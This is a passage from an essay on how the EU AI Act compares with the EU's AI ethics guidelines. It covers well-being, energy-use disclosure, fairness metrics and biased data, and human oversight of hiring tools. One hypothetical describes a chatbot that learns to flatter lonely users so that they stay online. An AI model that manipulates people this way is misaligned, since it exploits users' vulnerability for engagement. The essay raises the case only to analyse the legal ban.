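A recent experiment provides quantitative support for this reading. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested TERE4AI, an open-source tool that turns the Act into a list of requirements for a particular AI system. To build it, they had a language model extract norms (single obligations, prohibitions, permissions, exemptions or rights) from 30 core articles and annexes of the Act as amended in 2026. A second model, from a different company, accepted or rejected each norm. The first model then linked each accepted norm to at most three of the Guidelines' seven requirements, and the second model judged those links too.

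It accepted 537 links, of which 2 concern societal and environmental well-being. An even split across the seven requirements would have given about 77 each. The team also ran TERE4AI on an open-source program that ranks CVs for hiring, much like the example here. The tool produced 126 requirements, of which 74 were linked to accountability, 47 to human agency and oversight, 14 to fairness and one to well-being.

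Five AI ethics researchers rated a sample of 37 requirements rather than validating all 537 links. The sample was drawn from Articles 9 to 15 for the hiring program and a medical imaging tool, and the researchers said whether each requirement supported the principles linked to it. A majority agreed for 36 of them. The one that a majority rejected had a well-being link, which one expert described as "not explicit here". At least one expert also rejected the only other well-being link in the sample. Both links came from Article 13, possibly from the duty to state what computing resources a system needs. The true number of well-being links may therefore be smaller than two.

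The true figure could also be larger. The experts judged only the links they saw, so they could not catch any the models had missed. The limit of three links per norm may have excluded weaker connections to well-being, and the count covers only the 30 articles and annexes. The models may also have learned the common view of legal commentators, in which case their agreement with it adds little. The study relied on a single build without repeated runs. The exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but these problems cannot easily explain a gap between 2 and 77, which also matches what the articles contain.

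### The claim that Articles 27 and 40 require sustainability

By contrast, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) write in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that Articles 27 and 40 require systems to align with broader ethical and sustainability goals, including environmental protection and energy efficiency. From this they derive checks for assessors, such as confirming that a system tracks its energy consumption and that the organisation has an independent ethics committee.

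Article 40 of the EU AI Act places its energy duty on the Commission. Article 27 requires certain deployers, mainly public bodies and providers of public services, to assess the impact of a high-risk system on fundamental rights. Most private employers fall outside it. The assessment has six elements, including the people likely to be affected, the risks of harm to them and the arrangements for human oversight, but not energy or sustainability. Even if fundamental rights include environmental protection, the assessment covers harm to identified categories of people, and the electricity used to rank CVs does not harm any such group in particular. Parliament's 2023 version of the assessment included foreseeable harm to the environment, but the negotiators removed it.

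The method probably explains the error. Buscemi and colleagues sorted the Act's obligations under the seven requirements of the Guidelines and added four headings of their own, such as risk management. They intended the seven requirements to organize the obligations without adding duties beyond the law. But having a heading for well-being makes it tempting to list something under it, and the sources they give for the checks are UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, an auditors' manual and an academic work, none of which binds a company. Tracking energy use is still sensible, but an auditor who relied on the table would tell the software company that the AI Act requires it, and a policymaker might conclude that the EU had already dealt with the subject.

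### Measuring energy use

A binding rule on energy use would need an agreed way to measure it, and the Commission has been working on one. In November 2024, officials said they would set out a method in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, once they had one (Euronews, 2024). The AI Act allows the Commission to do this for the documentation of general-purpose models.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 includes a form on which model providers can record energy consumption. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Lagodinsky argued that the code excuses providers who lack energy data, although the Act allows estimates precisely so that every provider can give a figure.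 His objection is persuasive, because if providers may leave the field empty, the Act's only energy duty on companies becomes close to optional for those who sign the code. On 8 October 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into energy consumption and general-purpose models, encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Commission need not follow her advice.

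The European Commission ordered a study on measuring AI's energy use and emissions, and consulted companies on it from April to 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The consultation covered how easily companies can obtain energy data for both training and inference, and which performance indicators would suit a comparison, according to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*. The results are to feed into a measurement framework and perhaps an energy and emissions label. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label. The Commission can therefore specify how providers calculate a figure that authorities may ask to see, but would need new legislation to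 require a label showing that figure to customers.

### Does other EU law fill the gap?

One defence of the AI Act is that it does not have to address electricity use, which is not peculiar to AI and which the EU already regulates. The EU's emissions trading system caps the total emissions of power plants, so extra demand from data centres should in principle raise the price of emission permits and leave total emissions roughly unchanged. For electricity generated in the EU, this is a better tool than asking every software company to write about sustainability, but it does not cover a model trained in Texas.

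EU law also covers data centres directly. The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) puts their share of the EU's electricity use at about 2.5% and projects that their installed capacity will grow from about 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 by 2030. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme for data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of IT capacity. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the scheme would cover energy and water use, the reuse of waste heat and other factors, with the first labels due in 2027. The Commission also opened a consultation on minimum performance standards.

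These rules apply to buildings, so two ranking tools that run in the same efficient data centre both benefit from its good label, even if one needs ten times as much computing to produce the same list. Under the Guidelines, developers were meant to examine this kind of choice, but the only pressure on the wasteful tool is a higher electricity bill.

Democracy has more legal protection, but the protection depends on a service's size and subject. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce their risks to elections and civic debate. The 2026 amendment confirms that when an AI system is part of such a platform, this assessment is the first step in examining the system. A separate regulation governs political advertising, and the AI Act treats systems meant to influence voters as high-risk. Most of these rules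 do not apply to a chatbot with two million users that answers questions about candidates if its provider does not intend to influence voters.

The Guidelines' advice on social relationships has the least legal support. A company that sells an AI companion must tell users that they are talking to a machine and must not manipulate them in ways that cause significant harm. Very large platforms must also consider serious effects on users' mental well-being. None of these rules requires the ordinary maker of a companion app to check whether its users see their friends less often, which is the kind of monitoring the Guidelines recommend.

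The law covers the effects of AI on working life only in part. EU health and safety law requires employers to assess risks to their own workers, and a 2024 directive regulates automated management on digital labour platforms such as delivery apps. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states protect workers further. In Germany, an employer needs the consent of its works council, the elected staff body, for its guidelines on selecting people to hire, and since 2021 the law has stated that this includes guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. But a works council deals with only one employer and represents the people who already work there. If forty companies reject an applicant because of the same tool, no EU law requires any of them, or the software company, to assess the combined effect.

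## Fairness and the rules on biased data

Unlike well-being, fairness has a binding article among the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but that article, Article 10, is about data and deals only with bias. Fairness in the Guidelines also includes access, participation, the chance to contest decisions, and a just distribution of benefits and burdens. No provision requires anyone to assess who gains and who loses when employers start using software to rank applicants.

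### What providers must do with their data

The consolidated text of *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, covers the training data used to build a model, the validation data used to tune it and the testing data used to check the result. For all three, the provider must keep track of where the data came from, how people labelled them and what they are supposed to measure. Under paragraph 2(f) and (g), the provider must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. Paragraph 3 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If a system involves no model training, these duties apply only to its testing data.

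Suppose the software company trained its ranking tool on 20,000 old applications, each labelled with whether the employer hired the person. An examination might reveal that few of the applicants were over fifty, or that all of them applied in one country although the company sells the tool in another. The labels are a harder problem because they record what recruiters decided, so a tool trained on them learns the recruiters' preferences along with their good judgement. Article 10 helps by requiring the company to state its assumptions about what the labels measure. Deleting the column for sex would not be enough, because other details in a CV, such as a career break, can carry much of the same information.

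Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, finds two weaknesses in Article 10. The Act never defines "bias", and on a strict reading the article covers only the data that go into a system, not the results that come out. The Act directly regulates biased outputs only in Article 15, for systems that keep learning after sale and might learn to repeat their own mistakes. Meding also thinks the rules tend to overlook bias that comes from design choices in the algorithm.

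The rules on biased data can be read more broadly. Developers often detect bias by running the model on testing data and comparing the results across groups. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and the technical documentation must cover potentially discriminatory impacts. But even on this reading, the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds.

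### Three measures, three answers

Whether a tool looks fair can depend on the metric. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 from A are qualified but only 20 from B are. The tool picks 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants picked | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
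| Unqualified applicants picked | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All applicants picked (selection rate) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| Qualified people among those picked (precision) | 40 of 45 (89%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The error rates are equal, so a qualified person has the same chance of reaching an interview in either group. Overall, though, an applicant from A is almost twice as likely to reach one. Precision also differs, and a recruiter who finds that a third of the selected candidates from B are unsuitable may start to distrust all of them.

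No amount of tuning removes the conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants the tool picks, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants it picks. Then:

selection rate = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

qualified picks ÷ unqualified picks = (*t* ÷ *f*) × (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Even when *t* and *f* are equal across the groups, both results depend on *p*. The second formula gives 8 × 1 for group A, or eight qualified picks for each unqualified one, and 8 × 0.25 for group B, or two. To match A's precision while still picking 80% of B's qualified applicants, the tool would have to pick only 2.5% of B's unqualified applicants, and the error rates would then differ. To match A's selection rate, it would have to pick 45 people from B, at least 25 of them unqualified. Reducing A's picks to 24 instead would mean turning away at least 26 of its 50 qualified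 applicants. Even a tool that made no errors, and so had equal precision for both groups, would select 50 people from A and 20 from B.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) describes the dispute that made this conflict famous, which concerned COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants who did not go on to reoffend, and found that the software had wrongly rated Black people in this group as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer's answer was that a given score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because reoffending rates in the data differed between the groups.

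Neither Article 10 nor EU data protection law specifies how to measure bias. Grazioso and colleagues write that the choice falls to providers, standard-setters and ultimately those who interpret non-discrimination law. The software company could therefore truthfully report equal error rates and leave out the selection rates. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever metric makes their system look fair.

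The result of a check also depends on how the company draws its categories. Suppose the tool picks 30% of majority men, 50% of majority women, 50% of minority men and 30% of minority women, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women then have equal selection rates, as do the majority and the minority, so checking sex and ethnicity separately would miss the low rate for minority women. If the company tests every combination, many of the groups become too small for reliable rates. Grazioso and colleagues add that checks often reduce decisions to yes or no. If the tool sorts people into "interview", "reserve" and "reject", a check that counts only interviews would miss that most of the remaining applicants from A go on the reserve list while those from B are rejected.

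Error rates and precision also assume that applicants were correctly labelled as qualified or unqualified. If B's figure of 20 comes from recruiters who underrated B's applicants, equal error rates show only that the tool reproduces the recruiters' judgement equally well for both groups.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Filling in the table requires knowing who belongs to which group, but EU data protection law generally prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnic origin and health but, as Grazioso and colleagues note, not sex or age. The company can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups.

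Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful biases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Recital 9 gives the reason, which is that harmful biases can also result from what deployers do and can arise in systems that are not high-risk. The permission already applies, so that companies can prepare before the high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027.

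The conditions are strict. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit reuse, apply state-of-the-art security, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed them. These safeguards protect applicants but make testing harder. The employer cannot send its applicants' ethnic data to the software company, so the company tests on its own data and the employer on its own applicants. Once the data are deleted, checking the next version may require new data.

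For employers and others who do not have the high-risk provider's duties, the permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Article 4a allows an employer to find out that its cut-off produces 45 interviews for one group and 24 for the other, but does not require it to check. The employer also has a reason not to check, since the figures could become evidence against it in a discrimination case.

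### What non-discrimination law adds

Unlike Article 10, EU non-discrimination law is concerned with results. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground such as ethnic origin, whether or not this is intended. Biased software more often raises the question of indirect discrimination. This occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are appropriate and necessary. Because the definition covers disadvantage that a practice *would* cause, a company can assess a practice for indirect discrimination before anyone has suffered harm, as Grazioso and colleagues point out.

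In the example, the gap between 45% and 24% may be enough for a court to presume discrimination, though it does not prove it. The employer would then have to prove that it had not discriminated. It would probably reply that qualified applicants had the same 80% chance of selection in both groups. That is a good reply if "qualified" means holding a nursing licence for a nursing job, but a poor one if it means writing like a native speaker for a warehouse job. Grazioso and colleagues make the general point that treating a factor as a legitimate reason for different outcomes is itself a value judgement, and that the factor may stand in for the protected characteristic. So a court may start from the selection rates, but its decision will depend on reasons that none of the three measures includes.

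This law restores much of what Article 10 leaves out, but it has limits. The employment directives protect a fixed list of grounds that does not include social background. Article 10 goes further here, at least on paper, because it also covers biases that harm fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter lists social origin and property among its grounds of discrimination. According to Meding, it is also unclear whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises discrimination at the intersection of two grounds, as in the case of minority women above.

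The biggest practical obstacle is proving discrimination. A rejected applicant knows her own result but not the selection rates for each group. In its 2012 *Meister* judgment, the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count in her favour. The group figures from a bias test would help her, but Article 10 does not entitle her to them.

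### What the standards contain

Some experts consider it good design that the Act does not specify measures. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) argues that a broad law should be consistent and flexible, and that practical guidance should come from more specific instruments such as standards. *Standardised bias?*, an analysis of the role of European standards bodies, similarly describes how a general law lets legislators defer to organisations that can react faster. The Commission has asked the European standards organisations for standards on the governance and quality of data sets.

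Gornet tested this expectation in a chapter of her thesis. She took the charters that earlier surveys cite most and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and kept the three texts that contain a principle of fairness, including the Guidelines. In all three, fairness includes avoiding bias, making systems accessible and letting affected people participate. She then looked for English-language standards that address at least one of these aspects, using a British database of more than 400 AI standards, the lists of the international and European standards bodies, and her own knowledge of the field. She found 42, some still in preparation, and last updated the list in March 2025.

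Bias is the aspect of fairness that the 42 standards address most often, while accessibility and participation appear in fewer. Few published standards are devoted mainly to fairness, and only one of these, a British standard on inclusive data, deals chiefly with accessibility. Most mention fairness as one desirable property among several, much as the charters do. Nearly half of the 42 recommend a course of action, but the recommendations are broad, such as checking data for bias or assessing risks. Most apply to every kind of AI system, and the few written for one sector cover only biometrics and health care, not hiring.

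The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 comes closest to answering the question in the worked example. It defines measures based on selection rates, error rates and precision, but does not choose among them. No standard in the set specifies an acceptable gap between groups. Gornet concludes that fairness standards, which are supposed to make the charters precise, have largely become charters themselves.

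The counts are approximate. Gornet could not read some of the standards and relied on descriptions of them, and she left out data-quality standards aimed only at improving performance. Her set also predates the finished harmonised standards for the AI Act, which could be more exact. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the view that there is still no universal standard for fair AI.

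Gornet does not think standards should set thresholds, because permitting a certain gap would mean declaring some discrimination acceptable, and companies would stop once they were "fair enough". In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Gornet and Winston Maxwell argue that a standard cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because whether a right has been violated depends on context and a judge must decide it. This is a convincing argument against thresholds but a less convincing reason to leave the choice of measure open, since a standard could require companies to report all three measures without declaring any result lawful. Gornet herself favours standards that make such information available and comparable.

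### A toolkit for the missing parts

Others have used voluntary guidance to try to restore the parts of fairness that the rules leave out. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, describe HEAT, a toolkit for companies that must comply with the high-risk rules. They interpret the Act through what they call a "pro-justice" lens, drawing on feminist, anti-racist and disability-justice thought. In their view, "bias" has too many mathematical definitions to guide engineers, and the word suggests that a technology becomes neutral once its bias is corrected. They want developers to consider how a system shifts power between the people who run it and the people it affects.

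HEAT replaces the usual checklist with seven connected "spaces" to which a team returns throughout development. They cover the business and its principles, risks, stakeholders, design for users, data, the model, and monitoring after release. Some of the tasks follow the Act closely, but several go well beyond it:

- Before the company defines what its tool is for, it must justify using AI at all. It describes the problem, compares the tool with existing methods and answers known criticisms of similar systems. The company in the example would have to explain why software that ranks CVs is better than, say, a short work test.
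- The company involves the people whom the tool will affect, pays them for their time and leaves room for them to disagree. This can range from consultation to a lasting partnership in which they help decide the product's purpose.
- Before it collects data, the team considers the historical inequalities behind them. A team would have to ask why only 20 of group B's applicants count as qualified.
- The company appoints someone to oversee complaints and sets up a way for people to complain to it directly and seek redress.

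These tasks restore participation and contestability, and the duty to justify the tool comes close to the Guidelines' focus on who benefits. Hollanek and colleagues present them as true to the spirit of the Act, and suggest that protecting fundamental rights might require companies to give affected people real influence over the design. That is hard to accept as a reading of the law, because Article 95 expressly makes stakeholder participation voluntary. The toolkit is better understood as an argument for doing more than the law requires. Hollanek and colleagues also understate the law when they describe accessibility for disabled people as apparently voluntary, because Article 16 obliges providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements of two existing EU directives.

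The HEAT paper leaves the results of user testing for later publications, so it contains no evidence that HEAT changes what companies build. It acknowledges that practitioners seldom use AI ethics toolkits, and says this one was developed with industry partners for that reason. The demand for a justification will meet the most resistance, because a company whose only product is a ranking tool is unlikely to conclude that employers should not rank applicants by software. HEAT also does not settle how to measure fairness, since it leaves each team to select "appropriate" metrics.

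### Can an authority inspect fairness?

Defenders of Article 10 can reply that a narrow duty authorities can check is more useful than a broad one they cannot. An inspector can count how many applicants in the training data were over fifty, but she could hardly establish whether a company had spread the benefits of its tool justly. Article 74, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires providers to give national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary for their work. The authorities therefore need not rely on the company's assurances.

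Audits in another field suggest that such checks find real faults. *From Bias to Accountability* (Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI that uses geographical data. It reports that global data sets of building outlines miss rural buildings, which matters if a government uses them to plan flood defences. Another audit found that a system had sorted Malawian houses into three categories that hid large differences in durability, which disadvantaged owners of the weakest houses. An inspector could find comparable faults in a file of job applications, including in the labels. The review also found that published audits of this kind are still rare.

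The reply is a sound defence of having a data duty, but a weaker reason for having only that duty. Gornet cites studies in which models trained on perfectly balanced data still showed bias, so a tool can be biased even if its data passes inspection. Outputs are also easy to inspect. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited and to publish selection rates by sex and ethnicity. For the tool in the example, the published ratio between the groups would be 24 to 45, or 0.53.

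An EU authority could find the same figures in the company's documentation if the company had chosen to measure selection rates. If it had measured only error rates, the documentation would show two groups treated alike. The authority could compare the groups itself using the testing data, unless the company had already deleted the ethnic data, as Article 4a requires. To order a correction under Article 10, the authority would still have to explain why a ratio of 0.53 shows a bias that the company should have dealt with. Neither Article 10 nor any standard in Gornet's set contains a figure the authority could rely on.

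## Human autonomy and the duty of human oversight

If an authority cannot determine from Article 10 or any standard when a ranking is unfair, much depends on the recruiter who reads it. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on such people by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them. In the Guidelines, however, oversight is only one part of a requirement based on respect for human autonomy. Under this principle, people who deal with AI should keep full self-determination, and AI should not unjustifiably coerce, deceive, manipulate or herd them.

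The Guidelines divide this requirement, human agency and oversight, into three strands:

- Fundamental rights: where a system could harm them, developers should assess the impact before they build it. They should ask whether they can reduce the risks or justify them in a democratic society, and they should invite outside feedback.
- Human agency: users should have the knowledge and tools to make their own informed decisions about a system and, where possible, to challenge it.
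- Human oversight: someone should be able to intervene in the system's decisions, monitor its operation, or decide when and whether to use it at all. The less oversight people can exercise, the more testing the system needs.

The applicant's self-determination is at stake as much as the recruiter's. The Act's non-binding Recital 6 describes AI as a tool for people that should ultimately increase their well-being. Both ideas also have counterparts in the Act's articles, but these protect the applicant much less directly.

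### Assessing the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to do an impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, the duty covers public bodies, providers of public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but it exempts AI in critical infrastructure. Most private employers therefore need not do the assessment. A town council must do it before using software to rank job applicants, but a supermarket chain need not, even if it uses the same software to rank fifty times as many people.

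Even for the council, Article 27 is narrower than the Guidelines. The council does its assessment after the software is finished, too late to influence the design. It must plan what it will do if the risks materialise, and then notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results. It does not have to show that the risks are justified.

EU data protection law partly fills the gap for private employers. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results, so the supermarket will usually need one. It must assess the risks to applicants' rights and, where appropriate, seek their views, a step Article 27 does not require. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers who must do both assessments can refer in one to the relevant parts of the other, but a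 council whose data protection assessment deals mainly with privacy still has to examine discrimination separately.

### The ban on manipulation

For human agency, the strongest provision is the ban on manipulation in Article 5, which covers AI systems in every risk category. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To apply the ban, an authority has to establish all of the following:

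- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

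A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require a manipulative technique, but it requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The harm condition keeps the ban from covering much of what the Guidelines object to. Suppose a recruitment chatbot falsely tells an applicant that an offer expires within the hour, and she accepts a salary slightly below what she could have negotiated. An authority might not consider that harm significant. Herding is even harder to bring under the ban. If a job site's recommendations steer thousands of people towards the same few occupations without deceiving anyone, the site has probably not broken Article 5.

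The ranking tool is meant to influence the recruiter, not the applicant. Because harm to "another person" counts, the ban could in principle cover a tool that displayed invented confidence figures so that recruiters would accept its list. It would not cover a tool whose scores were wrong but not meant to deceive.

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) object to the word "purposefully" in the ban on manipulative techniques. They argue that it treats software as having intentions, and so directs enforcement towards what the system "intended" instead of what it produced and who configured it. The objection is only partly right. The ban also covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour, and, as they acknowledge, the provider need not have intended significant harm. But "purposefully" still qualifies the techniques. If a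 chatbot learned to flatter lonely users because flattery kept them online, its provider could argue that nobody had meant it to manipulate them. An authority might do better under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, which does not contain the word.

Beyond these bans, the Act ensures that the applicant will learn that the employer uses the tool, and she may later have a right to an explanation, but she cannot ask for a human reader instead. Data protection law comes closer to the Guidelines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An employer that rejects everyone below twentieth place unread would therefore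 struggle to defend itself, but if a recruiter looks over the list first, the employer will argue that a human made the decision.

### Article 14 applied to the ranking tool

Article 14 is meant to give that recruiter a real role. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does not mention autonomy. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the employer must give the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it remains free to organise its own staff.

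The provider must supply the system in a way that enables these people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor how it works. The software company might explain that it tested the tool only on CVs in German and English, and have the tool flag any others.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The company might put a warning in the instructions, or ask the recruiter for her own view of a CV before it shows the score.
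- Interpret the output correctly. The recruiter needs to know what a score of 82 measures, and whether it differs meaningfully from 81.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter must be able to interview someone outside the top twenty.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This matters for a machine tool but hardly at all for a list of names.

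Article 14 requires two people only for remote biometric identification, where both must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so one recruiter is enough to oversee a hiring system.

Developers need much more detail than this. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance staff and developers to turn Articles 9 to 15 and the rules on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for makers of recruitment tools. One question is how the company tells recruiters that two candidates' scores do not differ by a statistically significant amount. That information could decide the outcome for the applicant in twenty-first place, because without it a recruiter will naturally treat the cut-off as a real difference in merit. Punzi and her colleagues have not yet evaluated the toolkit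 empirically.

Oversight is harder when the recruitment tool uses another company's closed language model. The software company can study the model only from outside, for example by deleting a line from a CV and seeing how the score changes. With an open model, it could also analyse which parts of the text contributed to the score. The model's maker must give the authorities more documentation than it must give the software company. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the software company needs to comply, but the maker can still protect its trade secrets. The recruiter depends on the information that both companies decide to pass on.

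In practice, a recruiter can also override a high ranking much more easily than a low one. She can remove a name from the top twenty, but to reconsider the applicant in 300th place she must first open a CV she has little reason to read. If 300 people applied and each CV takes three minutes, reading the 280 outside the top twenty would take her fourteen hours, and the employer bought the tool to save that time. She could instead read thirty of them at random in an hour and a half to check whether the tool had missed anyone good. The software company could build such a sample into the tool, but Article 14 does not expressly require it.

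### Do overseers correct bad advice?

*Better Together*, a legal article on oversight in the AI Act, treats oversight as a way to achieve fairness, partly because humans can counter AI bias. Research had given reason to doubt this before the Act existed. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people descriptions of criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to predict who would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and the score influenced them differently depending on the defendant's race. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes other early results, including a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. In another, Kentucky judges at first followed a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually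 returned to their old habits.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before relying on it. Walter (2023) made a similar proposal for the draft AI Act in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, arguing that nobody should rely on oversight if tests showed that it failed to prevent harm or made it worse. The final Act requires providers to document an assessment of the oversight measures needed, but contains no express duty to test those measures on people.

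The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, later ran an experiment close to the hiring example. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy as "applicants". Each had five minutes to solve as many sums of four numbers as possible, and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. The team used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" one was given neither.

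The team then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between two applicants, twelve times each. Of these, 460 worked without AI, 474 had the fair adviser and 477 had the generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Those with an adviser saw a grade for each applicant and the characteristics behind it. The team told users of the generic adviser that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

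The warning had no measurable effect on how much people relied on the advice. Even when the adviser graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. They followed the fair adviser no more often than the generic one, and users of the two advisers rated them as equally fair.

The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals on average favoured women and Germans. The fair adviser removed the advantage for women, but German professionals still favoured Germans over Italians. The generic adviser shifted choices against Italians and towards men. Publications by Gaudeul and her colleagues differ slightly on how far the shift towards men went. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports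 an overall bias against women, but the detailed analysis in the full report finds a clear reversal only among male professionals.

The human resources professionals did not make up for this by choosing better applicants. Without AI, they picked applicants who had solved 59.1 sums on average, and with either adviser the average was 59.9. Had they always followed the advice, the averages would have been 64.8 with the generic adviser and 61.2 with the fair one. These two figures are probably too high, because the team trained the advisers on the same pool of applicants and kept no separate test data.

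EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people who have received little more than a warning. It did not test the oversight that Article 26 describes, because the team gave the professionals no training in spotting bias and no feedback on their choices. Follow-up interviews with 13 of them suggest that training would not solve everything. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Overseers with all the authority that Article 26 requires may therefore still not want to use it against their employer.

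A more recent experiment found much stronger reliance. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Taking an implicit bias test beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

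The two experiments differ in how closely people followed advice, perhaps because the European professionals had to state their own preferences before they began. In both, biased advice led to more biased choices even when a human made the final decision. Neither can establish how well oversight works in a real personnel department, and Kaya and Bogers (2026), one of whom works for the Danish job site Jobindex, write that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions are still scarce.

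These results make the wording of Article 14 look one-sided. It names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to distrust a machine's advice. Gaudeul and her co-authors interpret their findings as algorithm aversion. A warning against relying too much on AI could encourage a recruiter to override a fair ranking in favour of people like herself. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add that providers may find it safer to design systems that encourage overriding, although applicants who lose out when a recruiter wrongly overrides the system also have rights.

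### Can a company comply on paper?

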